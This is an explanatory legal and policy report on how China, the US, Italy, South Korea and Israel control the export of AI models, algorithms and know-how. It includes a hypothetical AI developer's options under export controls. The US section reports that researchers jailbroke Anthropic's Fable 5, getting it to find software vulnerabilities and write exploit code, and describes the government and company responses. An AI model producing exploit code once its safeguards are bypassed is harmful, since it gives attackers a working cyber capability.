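The 2023 and 2025 revisions had little to do with AI. In December 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 and, most prominently, banned exports of several rare-earth processing technologies. In July 2025 they restricted exports of technology for making battery cathodes (Zhong, 2025, *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published*) and removed controls on traditional Chinese building techniques (Geopolitechs, 2025, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*).

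Officials were already paying more attention to AI under the existing rules. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observed in *AI Companies Going Global (Part 3)*, an April 2026 guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that since 2025 regulators had increasingly looked behind the formal structure of AI transactions and examined more than changes of ownership.

In October 2026 the ministries proposed the catalogue's largest expansion into AI so far. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) listed 40 technologies to add, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, and invited comments until 15 November. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to the Xinhua report *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026).

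The draft would restrict exports of AI models based on the data used to train them, regardless of the models' size. China's data law uses "core data" for information that bears on national security and the foundations of the economy, and "important data" for a less sensitive tier. Yuyuan Tantian's *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About* (2026), a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains that the draft would prohibit the export of models trained on core data and then used to provide a service. Models trained on important data would need an export licence.

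The draft would also restrict exports of AI agents above a certain level of performance, and prohibit them if the agents mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would prohibit exports of software that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for AI tools that help find security flaws. The draft also covers some AI hardware. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for AI chips with stacked components, and Yuyuan Tantian mentions the high-speed links that join chips in large computing clusters.

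The way a company offers a restricted model abroad would decide whether it needs permission:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a paid programming interface | Outside the controls on model exports |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| On servers abroad in the Chinese company's own cloud | Licence, with automatic approval available |
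| In other local deployments abroad | Licence |
| As an open-source release | Automatic approval, almost at once |

A Chinese developer could thus sell a model's answers worldwide but would need a licence to install the model's weights on a foreign customer's servers. The ministry's treatment of company-owned clouds shows that it cares about who controls the weights as well as where they are. Once the weights are in a foreign data centre, however, China loses territorial control over that copy and must rely on its power over the company.

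Open-source releases are harder to reconcile with a policy of keeping technology in China. A published model is available to everyone, including foreign rivals the catalogue might otherwise exclude, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. Beijing seems willing to accept that loss for most models because it wants foreigners to use and build on Chinese AI.

A registration requirement in the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register with the ministry before transferring any listed technology, even if the export is already under way. The requirement covers sales, licences and changes that make a foreign entity the owner or ultimate controller of technology in China. A takeover or a reorganisation under a foreign parent could therefore require registration even if no files left China. Exporters must name the recipient,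 destination, intended use and expected price, so officials can learn of a transaction in time to use other powers against it.

Registration has not stopped all transfers. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese AI developers, had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. It was responding to fears of a ban on AI exports, so it had reason to choose reassuring cases. Two completed registrations in the first week are also weak evidence of how officials will treat a less welcome transaction.

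### Did China keep the algorithm or bargain with it?

ByteDance still owns the algorithm after more than five years of American pressure to sell, which supports the view that the 2020 revision of the export catalogue kept the technology under Chinese ownership. The revision gave the company a legal reason to refuse a full sale, and every later plan had to work around it. The 2026 joint venture received the right to use the algorithm but not ownership of it.

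ByteDance also had commercial reasons to refuse. It uses closely related technology in Douyin, its Chinese counterpart to TikTok, and a buyer with full rights to the algorithm could have become a strong competitor elsewhere. ByteDance reportedly refused to sell to Microsoft two weeks after the catalogue was revised, which is consistent with either the new rules or commercial motives. The catalogue would have mattered most if ByteDance's shareholders, many of them foreign, had wanted to accept a high price for TikTok and its algorithm together, but it is unclear whether they ever did.

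A version of the algorithm now runs in Oracle's American data centres, so the restriction did not keep it under exclusively Chinese control either. The joint venture's staff will learn from retraining it. ByteDance still has the engineers in China who can write the algorithm's successor, and that advantage may last longer than the exclusivity it gave up.

The other view is that the listing merely gave Beijing a veto to bargain with. The events of 2025 support this view, as China withheld approval after the April tariffs and then agreed to a framework during trade negotiations. The catalogue suits this use because its criteria include trade and industrial policy, and officials can change their decision without changing the law. The 2020 revision had already given China a say in what China Briefing describes as initially a matter between ByteDance and Washington.

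It is difficult to say what Beijing received in return, because the TikTok talks ran alongside disputes over tariffs, chips and rare earths, and neither government disclosed what concessions, if any, were made for the algorithm. The bargaining explains the timing of China's agreement better than its terms. A government interested only in bargaining might have offered a complete sale for larger concessions, but China insisted on a licence, the same basic division between ownership and use that ByteDance had wanted in 2020.

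China's veto also gave it leverage only because Trump wanted TikTok to stay open. The Supreme Court had upheld the ban, so a president determined to enforce it could have closed the app in the United States without China's consent. The algorithm would then have remained entirely Chinese, but ByteDance would have lost its American users.

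## United States export controls on technology and AI models

The United States controls the transfer of commercial know-how abroad mainly through the Export Administration Regulations. Like China's export catalogue, these rules apply whether or not anyone buys a company. They cover goods, software and technology with civilian uses, including those that also have military uses, while the State Department controls arms. The Commerce Department first used the regulations to restrict access to frontier AI models in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

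### When sending a file is an export

The regulations define technology, broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Software includes source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, which computers run.

An export is any shipment or transmission of a covered item out of the United States "in any manner", according to BIS. It does not require a buyer, a price or a contract. If an engineer in California sends controlled designs to a colleague in the company's London office, or flies there with them on a laptop, the company has exported them. Congress confirmed this in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the regulations. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, controls apply whatever the nature of the transaction, including a "voluntary decision" or an "inter-company arrangement". The rule follows from the purpose of the controls,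 because a file in London is subject to British law and anyone who breaks into the office can copy it, whoever owns the server.

Most export licence requirements are set out in public rules, but BIS can also impose one on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The government does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with a broader public rule. In 2025, the chip designer Nvidia received such letters about its sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

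### Foreign staff and deemed exports

Under the deemed-export rule, a demonstration, spoken briefing or site visit for a foreign national can count as an export, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers. The rule treats a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency as their home country, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The separate rules on arms exports count both countries.

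A similar rule applies abroad. If a company lawfully sends technology to Britain and then shows it to an Indian employee there, the law treats this as a re-export to India, unless an exception applies. Showing it to a British employee there does not count as a further export.

Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code. A foreign employee in California can therefore run a controlled program without causing a deemed export, even though sending the same program to London would be an export.

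### Why published material is exempt

The exclusion for published material applies whether a company publishes on a website, at an open conference or through a subscription open to all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical because a licence requirement would do little to keep foreigners from technology they can already download.

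Research is also exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. But the regulations cover a result once a company decides to keep it secret. A frontier AI developer can therefore discuss its published papers with anyone, but the government can still restrict exports of its unpublished training methods and weights.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

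The Commerce Department first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. It introduced the provision on weights made abroad with controlled chips, which also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* adds that the rule presumed that some cloud computing services would result in an unauthorised export of a controlled model.

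Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not formally repealed it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026), although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies relying on the announcement still faced some risk because the government has five years to bring a case.

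Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that Commerce had formally repealed the rule by early December 2026. The regulations therefore still listed model weights when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June. But Commerce had called the rule "ill-conceived", and it chose another legal basis for its order.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify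 several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon.

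Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before anyone exported or re-exported either model, transferred it within a foreign country, or released it to a foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It is part of the export-control process that Congress created in 2018 instead of widening CFIUS's powers over technology transfers. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos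 5* reports that the requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models but kept its older ones available. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, notes that users could open an account with little more than an email address and hide their location with common software. Even accurate locations would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners in the United States. Companies also had to check their automated systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for internal tools that sent employees' requests to the two models without the employees choosing them.

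Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. After testing the Amazon findings, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

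The public evidence supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, though most of it comes from the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government did not publish a technical assessment that outsiders could use to test its case. The official's comment about strengthening government systems suggests that officials were worried about the model's abilities in general, which fixing one jailbreak would not change.

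Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

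In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, and computing power for testing and research.

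Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The government thus gained lasting influence over the company's releases without having to defend the order against Anthropic in court.

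### Was using the models an export?

In Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control. The law fits them unequally:

| What the government controls | How well export law fits | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign staff who work with the weights |
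| Dangerous answers from the model | Arguably, if an answer helps someone build or use a controlled item | Foreign users who could obtain such answers |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful | All foreign users |

Ordinary users send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but not customers. Rozenshtein warns that it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw and, over time, made it hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

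The case for treating use of an AI model as an export depends on whether the company "releases" technology to the user. The Harvard Law Review describes this reading as a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that being able to access technology is not a release unless the person actually learns it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can extract much of a model's ability by training a competing model on a large number of its answers, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can work backwards from it to source code. Distillation is a stronger reason for Congress to change the law than for reading the present law more broadly.

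Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote on X that Lutnick's letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot or programming interface, Gizmodo reported.

Both legal powers that Lutnick cited raise further problems. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The 2018 law requires that, before Commerce controls an emerging technology, several agencies identify it through a process that includes public comment. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, too soon for a comment period on the models themselves. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and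 what evidence supported the finding on military intelligence.

The exclusion for published material creates a problem for Commerce. If letting someone use Fable releases its technology, Anthropic had arguably already published that technology on 9 June, when it released the model to the public. If use reveals nothing about the technology, there was no release to control. Commerce could answer that Anthropic's terms restricted what users could do with the model. The publication argument would not help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

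Another possible defence is the ban on using economic sanctions to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. The U.S. Code applies the exceptions in the sanctions law to controls on emerging technologies as well, although Harvard Law Review describes the ban as a limit that export rules lack. This does not settle whether an AI model or its answers would qualify as informational materials. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, argued that the exception applied when it sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had less reason to decide the question.

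These doubts are little help to a company that wants to leave the country, because moving would mean sending its weights abroad, which is plainly an export. The company could still argue that Commerce had no proper basis for requiring a licence, but it would have to win that argument before it sent the weights, or risk criminal penalties.

### Controls on models in late 2026

The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule removed the only general listing of model weights. Commerce can still require a licence by letter and has shown that it will do so within hours. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the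 government's request. Developers now have to consider such requests knowing that the government has restricted Anthropic's models.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend the government's export control powers to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the House did not think existing law covered such use. The bill had not become law when Commerce acted in June.

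Commerce has also tried to address remote access by controlling chips. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) reported on an interim rule in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule affects who can rent American-designed chips to build or run a model, but does not settle whether a foreigner who chats with an American model receives an export.

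### Northmere's newest model

Suppose Commerce sends Northmere a letter like Anthropic's, and that it validly controls the weights of the company's newest model for every country and every foreign national. Northmere wants its London office to take over work on the model. The regulations would treat its options as follows:

| What Northmere does | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights to its own servers in London | Yes |
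| Sends an American engineer to London with a readable copy | Yes |
| Stores a copy in London, encrypted to the required standard, and keeps the key in California | No |
| Gives a London colleague the key to that copy | Yes |
| Lets London staff use the model while it runs in California | Doubtful |
| Sends London an older model that the letter does not name | No, unless another rule requires one |

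Northmere could therefore prepare for a move by storing an encrypted copy in London, but the office could not lawfully use it without a licence. Congress has said licence decisions should generally take 30 days, but this deadline is not binding. Officials can also seize controlled items if they believe someone is about to export them illegally.

Moving Northmere's legal seat abroad would make matters worse, because the regulations treat a company incorporated abroad as a foreign person. If Northmere became a British company with an American subsidiary, the subsidiary would need a licence to give the weights to its parent, even if the file never left California.

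The effect on Northmere's 750 foreign nationals depends on where they work and their immigration status. Suppose 400 of them are in the United States, 150 with green cards, and the other 350 are in London:

| Foreign staff | Number | Access to the controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States with a green card | 150 | Unchanged |
| In the United States without one | 250 | Only with a licence, apart from refugees and others whom the law protects |
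| British, in London | 300 | Only once a licence covers the export to Britain |
| Other nationalities, in London | 50 | As for British staff, and possibly a further licence for their home country |

Up to 600 employees, a fifth of the company, could therefore lose access to the weights. Northmere has already seen its employees' immigration papers, though not its customers', so it could block the affected employees without switching the model off for everyone. The 250 of them in the United States could keep their jobs and work on older models, but the company would have to divide its research teams by nationality.

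Northmere might argue that these 250 should keep their access because weights resemble object code, which a computer can run but a person cannot usefully read. If weights count as object code, the deemed-export rule would not apply to them. The 2025 rule classed weights as technology, and Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both treat them that way. But that rule has been repealed, so Commerce would have to defend this view without a listing to cite. The argument would not help the London office, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

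The June letter covered two named models and did not mention the research behind them. If Northmere's letter used the same wording, the company could argue that the letter did not cover its training code and unpublished methods. Its London researchers could then use that code and those methods to train a successor on British computers. To prevent that, Commerce would have to control the methods as well as the model, and describe them precisely enough for the company to know what its staff could discuss.

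## Approval to move a headquarters, a plant or know-how abroad

Export controls could keep Northmere's newest weights in California, but they would not let the US government forbid the company to move its headquarters to London. Some governments control such moves even when nobody is buying the company. Italy and China have a veto under general law, and a company cannot pay to override it. Israel requires payment when know-how that the state helped to fund leaves the country. The United States obtained a veto over where US Steel is based as a condition of approving a foreign takeover. In South Korea, a company's duties depend on whether public money paid for the research.

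### Italy's golden power

Italy's "golden power" law of 2012 replaced special rights that the state had kept in privatised companies. The European Union had begun proceedings against Italy over those rights because they restricted the free movement of capital and the freedom of businesses to establish themselves in other member states. The 2012 law applies to any company that holds assets the government has listed as strategic, even if the state never owned the company.

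Such a company must notify the prime minister's office when its shareholders or board resolve to move its registered office abroad, according to the July 2024 text in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations database. If its listed assets are in defence, energy, transport or communications, the duty covers a move to any other country. If they are in fields added later, such as AI, it covers only a move outside the European Union. Companies must also notify the government of mergers, dissolutions and transfers that would put the listed assets under someone else's control.

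The company must notify the government before it carries out the resolution. The government then has 45 days to veto it, which requires a decision by the Council of Ministers. The government can pause this period once to question the company, which has ten days to answer, and once to question others, who have twenty. If the government does not veto the resolution in time, the company may carry it out.

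Ministers cannot veto every move that involves a listed asset. In defence, the move must threaten serious harm to essential defence or security interests. In the other sectors, ministers must find both an exceptional situation that existing national and European rules do not cover and a serious threat to the security and operation of networks and facilities or to the continuity of supplies. That test suits an electricity grid better than an AI laboratory, because ministers would have to explain which network or supply would suffer if the laboratory moved its legal seat to London. If conditions would be enough, ministers must impose them instead of a veto.

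If a company ignores the law, its resolution is void, and the government can order it to restore the earlier situation at its own expense. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction and must be at least 1% of the combined annual turnover of the companies involved. If a company fails to notify, the government can open a review on its own initiative.

Italy generally exempts reorganisations within a corporate group, but RPLT's *Italian Golden Power regime* explains that the exemption does not apply if the registered office leaves the European Union. The law also covers transactions within a group if they concern intellectual property in AI and involve a party from outside the Union. If Google's DeepMind laboratory were in Milan instead of London, the Italian government could therefore review a transfer of its algorithms to California, even though Google already owned the laboratory.

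European law still limits how Italy uses these powers. In January 2026, Italy changed its golden power rules for the financial sector in response to a formal notice from the European Commission (Merola, Rosi and colleagues, 2026, *Golden Power reform in the financial sector*). The Commission could similarly challenge a veto on a company's move to France, because EU law gives companies the freedom to establish themselves in other member states. A company moving to Britain or the United States could not rely on that freedom.

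The golden power depends on a formal decision by the company. A company that kept its seat in Milan and hired new researchers in London might never adopt a resolution that the law covers.

### The US Steel golden share

The United States has no general law that requires companies to get government approval before moving their headquarters abroad. It gained the right to approve such a move by one company, US Steel, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion. According to the law firm Weil, President Trump's order on the takeover involved a national security agreement that required US Steel to issue a golden share to the president or someone he designated. A golden share gives a government a veto over specified company decisions.

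US Steel needs government consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, to redomicile outside the United States, or to transfer production or jobs abroad. The government can also veto some decisions unrelated to leaving, such as changing the company's name. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would need the president's approval to reduce or delay $14 billion in planned investment.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the charter clause, which requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump or his designee for as long as he is president. When he is not president, the agencies that monitor the agreement for CFIUS decide. S&P Global identifies them as the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void" from the start. If the directors registered the company in Tokyo without that consent, American courts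 could treat the change as if it had never happened.

The government intervened in September 2025 over US Steel's plant at Granite City, Illinois, though that dispute was about keeping work going there rather than moving it abroad. In a letter of November 2025, Trump used the share to appoint a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, to the company's board. A government director can learn of a planned move long before the company asks for consent. Fortune (2025) noted that Britain, Brazil and China have long held similar shares in privatised industries, but described the American one as unusually broad because it gives the president oversight of ordinary operations.

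The terms suit a steelmaker, whose value lies in its mills and workers. An AI developer could keep its headquarters, legal seat and every existing job in San Francisco while training its next model abroad. A golden share in such a company would have to cover where it trains its models, where it stores the weights and who can copy them.

The US government could demand the share because Nippon Steel needed its permission for the purchase and would have lost the deal by refusing. An American company that is not selling itself has no such reason to agree.

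### South Korea's core technologies

South Korea controls particular technologies wherever they are held in the country. Its industrial technology law, translated in CSET's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), aims to keep technologies vital to national security or economic competitiveness from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge. The strictest rules apply to technologies the government designates as "national core technology".

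According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a company needs the industry minister's prior approval to transfer a core technology abroad if the technology received government research funding, but otherwise only has to file a report. The transfer rules cover other advanced technologies only if the government has also designated them as core. A company can therefore transfer some valuable, secret know-how abroad without approval under this law.

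The law also covers sales of companies that own the technology. Since February 2020, companies with core technology have faced approval and notice requirements for foreign investment, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms. Separate provisions cover the specialists who know the technology.

Amendments that the National Assembly passed in December 2024 make it harder for a company to avoid these duties by not asking whether its technology is on the list. The legal directory Chambers reports that officials can now require a company to submit to an official ruling on whether it holds core technology, and that a company found to hold it must register.

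The same amendments made it riskier not to report a sale. Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms* reports that if a holder of core technology does not report an overseas merger or acquisition, the minister can suspend the deal or order the parties to reverse it. The change took effect in July 2025. A company without state funding has the lighter duty of reporting a sale, but if it fails to report, it could be ordered to reverse a completed deal.

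The maximum fine for leaking core technology also rose, from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (less than $5 million), according to Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). The amendments extended criminal liability to people who know the technology will go abroad, whereas previously it covered only those who intended it to. Asia Business Daily's *Fines Up to 6.5 Billion Won for Overseas Leakage* mentions semiconductors, displays, shipbuilding and cars among the industries affected. The fine is small for a large chipmaker, so an order to reverse a sale would probably worry its directors more.

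### Israel's price for funded know-how

Israel applies its rule only to companies that have accepted a research grant from the state. The Israel Innovation Authority, which awards the grants, requires companies to do the funded research in Israel. A company repays the grant only if the project earns revenue. It then pays royalties of 3% to 5% of annual revenue until it has repaid the grant with interest. To sell or transfer the funded know-how abroad, a company needs the agency's approval and must make a further payment.

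The payment depends on the grants, the sale price, the company's research and development (R&D) expenses and the royalties it has already paid. In outline, the state takes a share of the sale price equal to its share of the research spending:

*Payment = sale price × (grants ÷ R&D expenses) − royalties already paid*

The company must pay at least the grants plus interest, less royalties already paid, and at most six times the grants, plus interest. If the buyer commits to keeping the company's R&D jobs in Israel for at least three years, the maximum falls to three times the grants, plus interest.

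Suppose a company received $2 million in grants, spent $20 million on R&D in total and has paid $0.5 million in royalties. The state funded a tenth of the research, so the formula starts from a tenth of the sale price. Leaving out interest, the company would owe:

| Sale price | Result of the formula | Payment due | Payment if R&D jobs stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million (the minimum) | $1.5 million |
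| $50 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $300 million | $29.5 million | $12 million (the cap) | $6 million |

In this example the payment stops rising once the sale price reaches $125 million. If the company sold its know-how for $10 billion, it would still owe only $12 million plus interest. The rule can therefore discourage the transfer of modest projects, but it has almost no financial effect on very successful ones, which a government presumably most wants to keep.

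In practice the price of moving know-how abroad has been low. The agency says that between 2005 and 2024 the median start-up transferring grant-funded know-how abroad repaid less than 1.5 times the grants it had received. The median covers only companies that went ahead with a transfer, so it does not measure how many stayed because of the rule.

Companies can also share know-how abroad without selling it. With the agency's approval, a multinational can license the funded know-how within its own group and pay 5% of the funded company's licence revenue, up to 1.5 times the grant, plus interest. In the example, it would pay at most $3 million plus interest. For non-exclusive licences to others, the company pays the state a share of the licence revenue equal to the grant's share of the related R&D expenses, up to the same cap of six times the grant.

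Israel also charges companies for moving production abroad. The law firm Herzog sets out the older terms, for grants requested before 25 October 2023. A company that moved less than half of its manufacturing abroad had to repay 120% of the grant plus interest, and one that moved at least 90% had to repay 300%. If the agency had approved the foreign manufacturing when it awarded the grant, the company repaid only 100%. The newer terms kept the higher royalty rates for companies that manufacture abroad.

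### China's Order No. 837

In 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed China's regulation on outbound investment, State Council Order No. 837, which took effect on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). China already required companies to get approval for sensitive investments abroad and to file details of others. The order keeps those procedures but gives them a higher legal rank, and it adds wider security powers and new fines.

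The order applies when someone in China gains ownership, control or similar rights over a business or asset abroad by putting in money or assets, or by providing financing or guarantees. A Chinese company that opens its own laboratory in Singapore is making an outbound investment, even though no foreigner has bought anything. Xinhua's full text, *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, covers companies, other organisations and individual residents. Investments in Hong Kong follow the same rules unless other provisions apply, so a company cannot escape them just by routing the money through a Hong Kong subsidiary. Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) says foreign-owned companies established in China also count as Chinese investors.

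#### Know-how that travels with staff

Article 13 forbids investors to export or use prohibited technology when investing abroad, and requires them to get permission before exporting or using restricted technology. It then lists ways know-how can leave without a sale or a file transfer: posting technicians abroad, organising staff to work there, giving technical guidance across the border and arranging training.

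Suppose a Chinese battery company builds a plant in Hungary and sends 30 engineers to start the production line. If they teach local staff a restricted process, the company needs an export licence, even if it sends no drawings and charges its subsidiary nothing. It does not need this licence if the process is unrestricted. Article 13 covers the people a company sends but does not mention engineers who resign and find work in Hungary on their own.

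Article 13 does not create a new licence. Rajah & Tann, a Singapore-based law firm, says it mainly brings existing duties together so that companies cannot avoid them by structuring a transfer as an investment. According to Lan, Wang and Xie (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, the 2001 technology export regulations were already broad enough in theory to cover free support from a parent company to its foreign subsidiary. But officials applied them mainly through contracts, and such support often involves no contract. Article 13 closes this gap by naming the activities themselves, which makes them easier to punish.

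Xie, Huang and colleagues, also at Han Kun, advise AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can use systems in China, including model parameters and research environments, and whether technical support or a customised model for a foreign client counts as an export. If the ministries adopt their October 2026 draft of the technology catalogue, which would restrict certain AI models, Article 13 would also apply when a company sends staff abroad to pass on that technology.

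*Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, a commentary in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, argues that Beijing could use the article to put pressure on a Western company that tries to move part of its supply chain out of China with the help of skilled Chinese staff. The wording allows this only if the transfer involves prohibited or restricted technology, but the government decides which technologies fall into those categories.

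#### The security review

Article 15 provides for a security review of outbound investments that affect or may affect national security. The law firm Reed Smith says security was previously one consideration in the general approval process. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and the Ministry of Commerce jointly lead the new review, according to Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026).

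The review also covers later transfers and disposals of the overseas assets. The Chinese battery company could build its Hungarian plant with full approval and still face a review ten years later when it sold the plant to a German buyer. Even if the plant, buyer and payment were all outside China, the seller would be Chinese. Lan and colleagues describe this as adding control based on nationality to control based on territory. They say a foreign reorganisation could also lead to a review if Chinese owners lose control of a strategic asset.

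Article 15 sets no deadline and does not define a threat to national security. When Lan and colleagues wrote in June 2026, the government had issued no detailed rules for the review. Companies could disclose security issues when they applied for investment approval, but those whose transactions needed no approval had no formal way to request clearance. Officials could still open a review on their own initiative. An Italian company can leave if the government misses its deadline, and a CFIUS clearance generally protects a buyer from a second review, but a Chinese company may have to decide without either assurance.

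The order sets modest fines:

| Breach | Fine on the company | Fine on each responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Making a prohibited investment and ignoring an order to stop | 0.5% to 1% of the investment | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Investing without the required approval or filing | 0.1% to 0.5%, or 0.5% to 1% if the company does not correct the breach | 20,000 to 50,000 yuan |
| Obstructing a security review or disobeying its decision | No amount set | No amount set |

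The maximum is 1% of the investment. The Chinese text writes this as 10‰ (parts per thousand), but Tracking People's Daily's English translation and the summary by Xie and colleagues both mistakenly give 10%.

Under China's rules, a company that put $200 million into a foreign laboratory without approval, and refused to correct the breach, would pay a fine of at most $2 million. Italy's maximum fine for a transaction of the same value would be at least $400 million. But the Chinese government can also confiscate illegal gains, order the company to stop the investment, make it sell the shares or assets by a deadline, and ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. A company whose future depends on a foreign laboratory would fear losing it much more than paying the fine. If the company also exported restricted technology without a licence, it would face additional penalties under the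 technology export rules.

### A developer with no grant and no golden share

Northmere has taken no state grant and issued no golden share. If it had grown up under each of these systems and now wanted to move its seat and research to London, its position would vary widely:

| System | What Northmere would need |
|---|---|
| Italy | Notification, and no veto within the deadline, if it holds AI assets listed as strategic |
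| South Korea | A report before transferring any technology designated as core |
| Israel | No approval or payment under the grant rules |
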